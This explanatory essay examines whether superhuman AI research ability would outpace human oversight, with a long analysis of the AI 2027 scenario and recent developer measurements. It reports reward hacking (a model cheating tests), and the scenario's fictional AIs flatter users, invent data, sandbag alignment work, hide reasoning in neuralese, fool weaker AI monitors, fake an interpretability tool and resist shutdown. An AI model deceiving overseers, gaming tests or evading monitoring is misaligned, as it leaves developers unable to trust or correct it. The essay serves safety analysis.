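# Superhuman AI research ability and the limits of human oversight

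## The argument and the terms it uses

Companies that build artificial intelligence use their current AI systems to help build the next ones. The systems write code, run experiments and sometimes suggest what to try next. Some researchers and developers expect this to lead to a superhuman AI researcher, a system that does all the cognitive work of AI research as well as the best human, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. Some of them also think that people would lose control of AI at around that point, because nobody could check the research as fast as it arrived or, eventually, tell whether it was right. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, is a well-known version of this argument. On this view, the danger comes from AI's skill at research, which it may acquire well before it surpasses people at everything else.

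Specialists disagree about nearly every step of the argument. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a closed workshop on the subject for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reported that participants differed widely on how likely the extreme scenarios were, but that most thought they were possible and warranted preparing for now.

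### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. It is built on a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly in response to the model's mistakes.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI development in stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine the model for use by training it further on chosen examples and by applying reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises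 bad ones. The reward may reflect what people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, whether an answer is correct. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications, then connect it to other software and deploy it, often inside the company first. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Testing, or evaluation, matters more for AI models than for ordinary software. Training sets a model's weights, so developers cannot fully predict what the model will do and have to find out by trying it.

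AI research looks for better ways to build and train models. Suppose a team suspects that a model would handle long proofs better if its training data included more failed attempts. Before the company commits to a full training run, someone has to write the code, assemble the data, train small models with and without the change, keep the runs from crashing, and decide whether the difference in scores means anything. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Claude's developer, Anthropic, divides such work into engineering (code, infrastructure, monitoring the training run) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting them, picking the next idea). The distinction matters because automation has not advanced equally in both. As of May 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remained well behind them in choosing goals.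 People in the field call this second ability research taste, meaning judgment about which questions to study, which experiments to run and which results to trust.

### Capabilities research and alignment research

Capabilities research makes AI systems more capable through better training methods, data and code. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, and to find out whether they do. Writers do not always separate the two. Toner and colleagues use "AI R&D" for capabilities work only, while *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also includes safety and security research under that name. So a finding that AI has sped up "AI R&D" may not apply to alignment research.

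Capabilities research also reveals mistakes faster than alignment research does. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes capabilities research as a tight loop in which researchers train a model, score it on a benchmark, change the training and repeat. Alignment research lacks that loop because researchers want to know whether a powerful model would act against its developers' intentions when it had the chance to do serious harm, and they cannot safely give it that chance. They study indirect evidence instead, such as tests of honesty, experiments on weaker models and measurements of a network's internals, and then have to judge what it implies about the powerful model.

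Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear success criteria that experts agree on, from hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Alignment and capabilities research each include both kinds. Writing the code for an alignment experiment is fairly crisp, while deciding which capabilities project deserves next year's computing budget is fuzzy. Alignment research has more fuzzy tasks, and its errors are harder to discover.

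Two kinds of misbehaviour come up throughout the debate, reward hacking and scheming. Reward hacking means raising a measured score in a way that defeats the purpose of the measure, for example by rigging a program to pass its tests instead of fixing it. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7, given impossible coding tasks, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. A model can hack rewards without scheming, since taking a shortcut requires no hidden long-term aim. Some authors use "scheming" more narrowly, for a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power later, so estimates of how common it is are hard to compare.

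### Oversight and signatures

Chan and colleagues define oversight as the extent to which people understand a research process and exercise informed control over it. Informed control depends on understanding.

A manager must approve every expense claim in her department. On the last Friday of the month she has 300 claims waiting and one hour left, which gives her twelve seconds for each. She opens a few, sees nothing odd and approves all 300. She has followed the procedure, since no money moves without her signature and she could have refused any claim. But she has no idea whether the client dinner in claim 212 took place. She could reject every tenth claim to show firmness, which would be a kind of control, but it would hardly be informed control because she still wouldn't know which claims were valid.

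The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. Labelling data is very different from work in a research laboratory, where the reviewers are experts with a stake in the result, but those reviewers would have little effort to spare for corrections.

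The manager's case also shows the weakness of rules that require only approval. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists, called for a ban on AI systems copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) says developers should honour that call, and interprets it as requiring human oversight until someone produces a strong safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. Under a weaker interpretation, a signature would be enough. Chan and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the shortfall between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets.

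### From Good's machine to automated research

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that "self" describes only the structure of the process, in which AI improves the making of AI, so no single program has to rewrite itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, found the term applied to anything from a chatbot revising its own draft to systems that conduct research by themselves. Only the latter are relevant to the argument here.

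The idea that machines could design better machines predates modern AI. According to a timeline by lukeprog (2012) in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, the mathematician John von Neumann remarked in 1949 that automata above a certain complexity might produce automata more complex than themselves, and Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would at some stage take control. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its lasting form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which imagines a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under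 control. Many quotations of the passage omit this proviso. Good favored building the machine, and the paper opens by declaring that human survival depends on building it early.

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether an AI system could improve itself very quickly, and their exchange was later collected as a book. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) located the weak point of the argument for an intelligence explosion in the proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Returns might instead diminish, as in his example where a 10% gain yields a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even over endless generations, these gains compound to only about 21%. Yudkowsky later recast the question as one about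 growth rates, meaning how much ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself.

Chalmers also showed that the argument does not require general intelligence. It needs a capacity that amplifies itself, meaning that a system with more of it can build systems with still more. It also needs a second capacity that people care about and that rises with the first. He suggested programming ability as the first capacity. He allowed that the process could start from a system far below human level overall, though he doubted that such a system was easy to find. In today's claim about automated research, the self-amplifying capacity is skill at AI research. OpenAI aims to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in May 2026 put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the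 end of 2028 at more than 60%.

The worry about oversight does not depend on an explosion like Good's. Progress might speed up for two years and then level off permanently, as in Chalmers' shrinking series. If people lost track of the research during those two years, they would still be left with systems they did not understand.

### The six premises

Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. AI will match and then surpass people at AI research.
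2. Research will then move much faster.
3. Its output will exceed the hours people have for checking it.
4. Some of it will exceed people's ability to judge it, however many hours they have.
5. Automatic tests and AI checkers will not fill the gap.
6. Developers will press on anyway.

The conclusion is that people stay formally in charge but no longer know what they approve. Toner and colleagues make nearly the whole argument in their account of the workshop. They write that heavily automated research would probably produce fewer results that people can read and leave less time to review them, while competition pushes the leading companies to hurry.

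The second premise does not clearly follow from the first. Toner and colleagues describe four ways automation could go. In one, AI does a growing share of the work and the productivity boost rises from perhaps 20% to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond. In another, automation spreads but each improvement yields less, and progress fizzles. In a third, the tasks AI cannot do limit overall progress, a pattern engineers know as Amdahl's law. In the last, progress may be very fast but keeps creating new work that only people can do. People remain closely involved in the third and fourth cases. Workshop participants doubted that evidence could settle the matter in advance, because each camp can dismiss a contrary result as a temporary bottleneck or as an easy task that was automated first.

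Premises 3 and 4 sound alike but call for different remedies. If reviewers lack time (premise 3), adding reviewers or slowing research would solve the problem. Neither would help a reviewer assess a result built on mathematics that no human has learned, a possibility Chan and colleagues raise. Premise 4 could therefore hold even if premise 2 failed and research continued at today's speed.

The fifth premise rules out a technical solution, and it is the one optimists have the most grounds to dispute. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents leave logs of their work and can be monitored constantly, in ways no human employee would accept. Automated checkers might also come to outperform human ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* counters that, without research breakthroughs, there is no reason to accept AI review as adequate. This puts the burden of proof,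 arguably correctly, on those who would rely on automated checkers, but it does not show that the checkers must fail.

Premise 6 is a claim about companies, and much depends on it. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck in its own work. Such a bottleneck shows that oversight is working, because the company waits while someone reads the code. People lose track only if the company stops waiting. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. At present, nobody has a way to meet that condition. Anthropic also warns that a slowdown that only let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

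### Three outcomes that people run together

"Losing control" can mean that people fall behind the research, that they approve an unsafe system by mistake, or that an AI system deliberately works against them. The six premises, if true, establish only that people fall behind. A company that understood very little of its own research could still release a harmless system if the research happened to be sound, though it would be relying on luck or on trust it could not justify.

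Mistaken approval can also happen when people keep up with the research. Nineteenth-century physicists could follow their own field and still believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light. Bowkis and colleagues use this example to show how a whole discipline can misjudge its evidence. Physicists had time to correct their mistake, but in alignment, an over-optimistic verdict could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the error. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen even if no AI system is scheming. They distinguish it from sabotage and from failures in which researchers know they have found no way to align the next system, and so can still decide not to build it.

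Deliberate opposition also requires an AI system with aims of its own and the ability to act on them undetected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this active loss of control and distinguishes it from passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that their control weakens. Its evidence on deception and evasion concerns the active kind and doesn't show much about whether reviewers can keep up. If reviewers fell behind, sabotage would be easier to hide and honest errors easier to miss. But a scheming system would not have to wait for that, because it could plant a flaw in a short script even when a reviewer had plenty of time to check it.

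## How AI 2027 describes people losing track of AI research

*AI 2027* presents the argument as a story with dates. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation that runs on donations, published it on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, the organisation's executive director and the story's lead author, had earlier worked on scenario planning at OpenAI. He wrote it with the forecaster Eli Lifland, the AI safety researcher Thomas Larsen, the student Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them livelier. The story follows two invented companies, the American OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent, from mid-2025 to about 2030, and has two endings.

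The authors wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, asking after each what would happen next. When they reached the end, they scrapped the draft and repeated the process. AI 2027 draws on trend extrapolation, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The authors consider the part up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, since it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. They thought events in 2027 could plausibly happen about five times faster or slower than the scenario describes.

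In a 2026 podcast interview (AXRP episode 50), Lifland said the authors tried to make AI 2027 follow what they thought most likely on the large questions, such as timing, government involvement and whether the AI turns out misaligned (pursuing aims its developers did not intend). He said they also filled in many details they knew were individually unlikely, because a vague story would have been less useful.

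### Four milestones

The authors mark the path to superintelligence with four milestones. The dates are those of the ending in which the race continues.

| Milestone | What the system can do | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all the cognitive work of AI research | August 2027 |
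| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task much better than the best human | December 2027 |

The dates are slightly inconsistent, because AI 2027 does not introduce its superhuman AI researcher, Agent-4, until September. Either way, for a few months people are in charge of a system that is better than they are at AI research but not yet at everything.

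AI 2027 (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) estimates the time between two milestones by first estimating how long the step would take if only humans worked on the software. It then shortens that time using the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI help than with human researchers alone. A step that needs ten years of human work takes one year at a steady multiplier of 10. The multiplier includes the time that experiments take but leaves out progress from buying more chips, which AI 2027 estimates is about half of all AI progress. So when the multiplier reaches 10 in the story, AI as a whole advances only about five times as fast as before. AI 2027 describes its multipliers as highly uncertain, so its dates are uncertain too.

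### Oversight from January to September 2027

In January, each OpenBrain researcher starts managing a team of Agent-2 copies, which triples the pace of algorithmic progress. Agent-2 never finishes training, and OpenBrain updates its weights every day, so safety tests apply to a version the company has already replaced. Only a small group knows what Agent-2 can do. Kokotajlo and colleagues put this group at 200 OpenBrain staff, of whom 140 work on capabilities and 10 on alignment, plus 50 government officials. In February, Chinese spies steal the weights, which makes the race closer.

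Agent-3 automates coding in March. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because coding is just one part of research and experiments need scarce computing power. The human engineers stay on to manage the copies, whose research taste is still weak.

By April the staff can no longer check Agent-3's work themselves. It has more knowledge of machine learning than most of them and works much faster, and people need several days to double-check one day of its output. They use Agent-2 to help supervise it, which keeps their workload manageable, but Agent-2 is the weaker system. In May the government requires security clearances, and the company sidelines or fires some employees who sympathise with AI safety, fearing they might leak.

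In June the multiplier reaches 10. Most staff cannot contribute usefully, and some do harm by micromanaging their AI teams. The best researchers still help with planning and research taste, but when they suggest an idea, the AIs often reply that they tested it three weeks ago and found it unpromising. People work in shifts around the clock just to follow what is going on. Research would still slow by half without them.

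By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are running at about 50 times human speed, and OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. The staff "can barely follow along anymore". AI 2027 compares the staff's position to that of the company's board of directors. A board can dismiss a chief executive, but it relies on that person for much of what it knows about the company.

### How many people would checking take?

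In its entry for April, AI 2027 says, "What Agent-3 does in a day takes humans several days to double-check." If this describes one copy and "several" means three, 200,000 copies would create 600,000 person-days of checking every day. OpenBrain would need 600,000 people checking every day, or 840,000 if they had weekends off.

If the 200 people in the silo did nothing else, they could check 67 copies, or about one in 3,000. The ten alignment researchers could check three. Checking 1% of the copies would take 6,000 people, and AI 2027 compares OpenBrain to a technology company of about 3,000 people.

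This reading assumes that the sentence is about one copy of Agent-3. If "Agent-3" means all the copies together, three people could check all their work, and the problem would disappear. The one-copy reading fits the story better, because Kokotajlo and colleagues announce only in the September section that they will use an agent's name for the whole collective, and they write that people can monitor no more than a small minority of Agent-3's output. Counting in units of the best human coder instead gives 50,000 workers, who would need 150,000 checkers, which is still 750 for every person in the silo.

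If anything, three days looks low for checking a single copy's daily work. A copy running around the clock at 30 times human speed does about 90 eight-hour working days of thinking each day, so checking it in three working days would have to be 30 times faster than a person doing the work. That is more plausible for crisp tasks than for fuzzy ones.

### Why nobody can establish what Agent-4 wants

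The authors give four connected reasons why OpenBrain cannot find out whether its AI is honest.

In AI 2027, one reason people lose track of AI research is the way the models are trained. OpenBrain rewards its models for succeeding at difficult tasks and, to a lesser extent, for honesty. The honesty training works on well-defined machine learning problems, where the researchers can tell honest answers from dishonest ones. Elsewhere, it rewards whatever looks honest. At first, Agent-3 flatters its users, covers up failures and sometimes invents data. These incidents become rarer as training continues, but the researchers can't tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying.

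The AI supervisors are also too weak. Agent-2 monitors Agent-3, and Agent-3 monitors Agent-4, which has a good idea of how to impress its supervisor. OpenBrain cannot watch everything closely in any case. Kokotajlo and colleagues calculate that if it uses 1% of its computing power on monitoring, with a monitor that needs a tenth as much computing power as Agent-4, it can cover a tenth of Agent-4's processing. In the race ending, the gap between the supervisors and the AIs they monitor grows. Agent-5 is cheaper and faster to run than its predecessors, nobody wants to pay more for a less capable AI, and Agent-2 does most of the monitoring.

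People also can no longer read the models' reasoning. Today's models work through problems in written text, called a chain of thought, which researchers can inspect. In March 2027, OpenBrain replaces this text with what AI 2027 calls neuralese, in which the model feeds its internal numerical state directly back into itself. A token, the word or piece of a word that a model writes at each step, carries about 17 bits of information. OpenBrain makes the change because the internal state contains thousands of numbers and might carry over 1,000 times as much. Afterwards, anyone who wants to follow Agent-3's reasoning has to ask it for a summary or try to interpret the numbers with limited tools.

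The remaining evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial. Agent-3 discovers that copies of Agent-4 with random noise added do better on some alignment tasks, as though Agent-4 had been trying to do them badly. Probes, which are detectors trained on a network's internal activity, keep flagging thoughts about deception and AI takeover. Experiments on deliberately misaligned models show that OpenBrain's methods would probably miss a schemer. The optimists in the company have an answer to each finding. They say that probes give false alarms, that Agent-4 has to think about deception when it does alignment research, and that showing the methods would miss a schemer doesn't show that Agent-4 is one. Meanwhile, Agent-4 runs much of the company's daily business, including its cybersecurity.

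The safety team proposes to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. The executives are interested, but DeepCent is two months behind.

### The October vote

A whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a joint Oversight Committee with the company. The concerned researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up America's lead, unless the government sabotages the Chinese project or negotiates a last-minute treaty. The story splits into two versions at the committee's vote, which is 6–4 in both.

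In the race ending, the committee keeps Agent-4. OpenBrain applies some quick fixes, the warning signs stop, and Agent-4 carries on more carefully. It designs Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4. When people ask about its research, it pretends that the work is too complicated for them and gives needlessly confusing explanations. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that some, but not all, of the research really is beyond human understanding. The staff can't tell which parts are, which makes it easier for a dishonest system to deceive them.

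Agent-5 builds a fake tool for reading networks' internals. The tool gives correct results in every test case but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. In mid-2028 people still approve high-level decisions, but they almost always accept what Agent-5 recommends. The American and Chinese AIs later arrange a sham peace treaty under which a jointly designed successor replaces them both. In mid-2030 that successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

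In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain locks the memory that the copies of Agent-4 share, so they have to write to each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which multiplies its expertise fivefold. The researchers question isolated copies about the same past research. The copies can't agree on a story and contradict one another, which gives OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. OpenBrain then builds Safer-1, which is still misaligned but reasons in readable English, so people can see what it is plotting. Safer-1 is also much less useful, with a multiplier of 20 against Agent-4's 70. The researchers read the thoughts of many misaligned models, adjusting the training each time, and in January 2028 they produce Safer-2, which is aligned.

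By April 2028 in the scenario, almost a million AIs are doing research, and the human alignment team "can't hope to keep up". The AIs wrote most of the tests and most of the safety case for the newest model, Safer-4. Some team members beg for more time. With DeepCent close behind, the company refuses, and things turn out well.

People lose track of the research in both endings, and the slowdown only delays this. It gives them a few months with models whose reasoning they can read, and in the story those months are enough to solve alignment. Lifland agreed with AXRP's interviewer that humanity is luckier in the slowdown ending than it should expect to be. The authors had tried to write a version that would still work if solving alignment took longer than two or three months, but could not find one that seemed realistic to them.

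### What the authors argue and what they stipulate

AI 2027 has supporting forecasts of computing power, timelines, the speed of takeoff, security and AI goals, some of which shaped the story more than others. According to Lifland, the compute forecast came early and was used more or less directly. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, when moving the plot by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting. They influenced the spacing of the milestones, but mostly they explain the reasoning behind dates the authors had already chosen.

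Much of the plot has less support than that. Agent-4's goals are one guess among many, and Lifland recalled giving this guess a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Kokotajlo and colleagues also chose to have the safety team catch Agent-4. They think it "very plausible" that such scheming would go unnoticed, so the story may be more optimistic about OpenBrain on this point than they are. If the team had missed it, there would have been no memo, committee or vote.

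The use of neuralese is the choice that matters most for oversight. AI 2027 says that leading companies were probably not using it in their frontier models at the time of writing, and forecasts that it would become worthwhile by April 2027. If it did not, models might still learn some other private language, or learn to pass hidden messages in innocent-looking English. But AI 2027 also allows that the first AIs to automate AI research may think in mostly faithful English. Misalignment would then be much easier to notice, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". The slowdown ending depends on AIs reasoning this way. It is therefore more useful to ask whether real models' reasoning will stay readable than whether the scenario has the right year.

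AI 2027 also assumes that a rival is two months behind, and this accounts for most of the pressure on the committee. With a year's lead, OpenBrain could have shelved Agent-4 without giving up much. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario the same organisation published in January 2026, instead has two competitors only a month behind OpenBrain and an Agent-4 that resists being shut down. It treats such resistance as plausible in a system that capable and that misaligned, which casts doubt on AI 2027's slowdown ending, where the shutdown is uneventful.

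AI 2027 shows that its premises can fit together in one sequence, but it is not evidence that the events will happen. A reader who rejects the conclusion can point to the month where they think the scenario goes wrong.

### Changes of date

At publication the authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later, meaning they thought the event would more likely than not come after 2027. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, while the group's model gave December 2028. In July 2025 the authors added a note that corrections had pushed the forecast's median back by a year and a half.

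The AI Futures Project made a bigger revision in December. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because the authors now expected less help from AI before then. The *Independent* quoted Kokotajlo as saying that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario and that his own prediction was now around 2030. The *Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction". *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replied that the press reports contained substantial errors.

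The forecast dates then moved earlier again. By then the forecasts were for the Automated Coder, a slightly weaker milestone than the superhuman coder. A company has reached it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Coding agents had improved faster over the preceding months than either had expected.

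In its newest forecast, from August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimates that AI has been progressing at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. If it continued at 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The forecasts assume that nobody slows development down. Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the update with Kokotajlo and Lifland, considered his model overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. According to a reader's comment on the post, Kokotajlo's median for the superhuman AI researcher is December 2028, a month after his median for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. This reverses the scenario's order, but both estimates are too uncertain for a one-month difference to mean much.

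The August update favours a new method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo puts current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift at which coding is automated at 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so coding would be automated in May 2028. The result depends heavily on the starting figure. An internal survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average uplift of 4, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. Kokotajlo takes a rough lower bound of 1.04 from a study by METR, an organisation that tests AI models' abilities. With that starting figure and the same other assumptions, the date would be spring 2030.

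### Objections to the forecast

The best-known sceptics think that the scenario's first step, the coding agents, will take much longer. Six months after AI 2027 was published, FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting group that helped write the original timelines forecast, contrasted it with the views of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who saw "over-prediction" in the industry. When asked what would take a decade, Karpathy answered, "Actually making it work." Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, and the April revision is based largely on that progress. Karpathy's point applies more strongly to the later milestones, where success is harder to define than in coding.

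Readers of the August update objected to its use of uplift, the speedup programmers get from AI, to judge how much work remains to be automated. They argued that a company whose programmers work 20 times faster with AI still has programmers, while a company with none needs AI that can plan the work as well as carry it out. Someone replied that AI is taking over the work gradually, so uplift is a fair sign of how much remains. That seems reasonable for most of the work, but the extrapolation could still fail at the end if the last few tasks are of a different kind. Other readers distrusted the update's use of AI companies' revenue as a second measure, because sales can grow without any improvement in capability.

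These objections are all about timing. If the Automated Coder came in 2035, OpenBrain could still lose track of its research through the same steps as in the story, though researchers would have had eight more years to develop better ways of checking it.

Grading its own plot, the AI 2027 team judged the early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", very accurate and the next one, "China Wakes Up", a miss. As far as the team can tell, China has not merged its AI projects or given them overwhelming priority. The best Chinese models trail the American ones by about seven months, close to the six months in the story for mid-2026. The two-month gap that frightens the fictional committee at its October vote comes later, after the theft of Agent-2 and China's national consolidation, and nothing equivalent to either has happened so far. Competition among American companies might put a real committee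 under the same pressure, as it does in the January 2026 scenario.

Neither ending of *AI 2027* was meant as advice. Its authors published their recommendations in July 2026 as *AI 2040: Plan A*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan calls for a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China. Larsen told Axios that development would then take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year".

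## What counts as superhuman research ability and how near AI is to it

The argument's first premise is that AI will match and then surpass people at AI research. This is hard to test as stated because AI research involves several jobs, and a system can be far better than any person at one and poor at another. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, divides the work into six phases. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) used these phases to classify the work of the company's own agents. The table applies them to the earlier example of a team that wants to know whether training on failed attempts helps a model with long proofs.

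| Phase | What it covers | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Whether long proofs deserve a team this quarter |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Which models to train and compare |
| Build | Code and datasets | Collecting failed proofs, writing the training code |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving models | Keeping the runs from crashing |
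| Analyse | Experiments, models, outside work | Whether a two-point gain is real or noise |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | A summary for the people planning the next model |

*AI 2027* defines a superhuman AI researcher as one that can do all six as well as the best human. People could become unable to follow the research well before AI reaches that level.

Building and running produce most of the material that someone has to check. An AI system no better than an average engineer could produce more than its reviewers can check if it were cheap and ran in thousands of copies. Analysing and communicating matter because people rely on them when they make decisions. If an agent judges that the two-point gain is real and writes the summary, the people planning the next model still choose what to do, but they base that choice on the agent's account of the evidence. Leaving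 decisions to people protects oversight only as far as they can tell whether that account is right.

Handing over the routine work may also make researchers worse at spotting errors. Chan and colleagues point out that those who stop doing hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge of systems and code that this requires. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is only one person's account, but it dates from a time when Claude was clearly weaker than people at choosing goals.

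OpenAI's agents do most of their work in the middle phases. In January 2026, research and infrastructure code dominated their output. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and the monitoring of runs, while high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. However, OpenAI measured output in tokens, and cancelling a project takes one line while coding its replacement might take 100,000 tokens. Token counts would therefore not reflect most of any influence agents had on decisions.

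### Anthropic's tests of Claude

Anthropic gives every model it releases the same exercise. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a 4x speedup. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3x, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was reaching about 52x.

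Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that real training runs would not speed up by anything like 52 times. The comparison with a person working on the same code is more informative. Claude's version runs about 13 times as fast as the one a skilled person produces in most of a working day. Anthropic gives no figure for a person who had a week, who would presumably get further. Still, this is superhuman performance in the ordinary sense, on a task with a fixed goal and a timed result.

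Choosing the next step in an investigation is closer to what researchers mean by taste. To test it, Anthropic went through sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that sent the session off course before it recovered. Various Claude models were given only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

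In all 129 moments, the researcher's choice had room for improvement. Many sensible suggestions would beat a poor choice, and the judge already knew that the researcher's choice had turned out badly. As a check, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 other moments, where the researcher's next choice had been strong. The models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time in those cases.

Neither percentage tells us how often Claude would beat a researcher over an ordinary day, because that depends on how often researchers go wrong. Suppose that a share *d* of their decisions are detours and the rest are strong. Taking both figures at face value, Claude wins

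0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*)

of the comparisons. If one decision in ten is a detour, that comes to about 24%. If half are, it comes to 42%. Claude would win more often than it lost only if more than about 68% of the researchers' decisions were detours, and people who went wrong that often would not keep their jobs for long. Real sessions also contain many middling decisions, which neither set covers, so this is only a rough guide.

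Anthropic says the test is not a like-for-like comparison of human and model judgment. It uses the 129 moments to compare models with one another, and the selection distorts that comparison much less because every model faces the same moments. The rise from 51% to 64% is decent evidence that Claude's judgment improved. That judgment is still hard to use during a session, because Claude's suggestion is usually better when the researcher is about to go wrong and usually worse when they are not, and the researcher doesn't know at the time whether they are about to go wrong.

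### What OpenAI's agents finish

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so 3.1 agent-workdays is about 25 hours of agent activity for each day that a person works, or roughly one agent per person running around the clock. Jungco pointed out in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) that this is not evidence of 3.1 times as much research. An agent that spends all night retrying a broken script adds more than a workday to the total. By October, the average had risen to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's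 *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

Success rates are more informative than running time, but they depend on how success is judged. In the September report, an AI agent classified each task's outcome. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Leaving them out is reasonable, but it probably removes many of the fuzzy tasks, so the results mostly describe work that is fairly easy to check. Anthropic also relies on an AI judge for its comparable figure, a 76% success rate in May 2026 on the most open-ended tasks its staff gave to Claude.

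Agents' success rates at OpenAI generally rose between January and July. But over the six months before the report, humans still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

OpenAI's November figures are for tasks that agents completed without human intervention. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. These are averages, and success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a high of 79% for monitoring training runs and a low of 25% for complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

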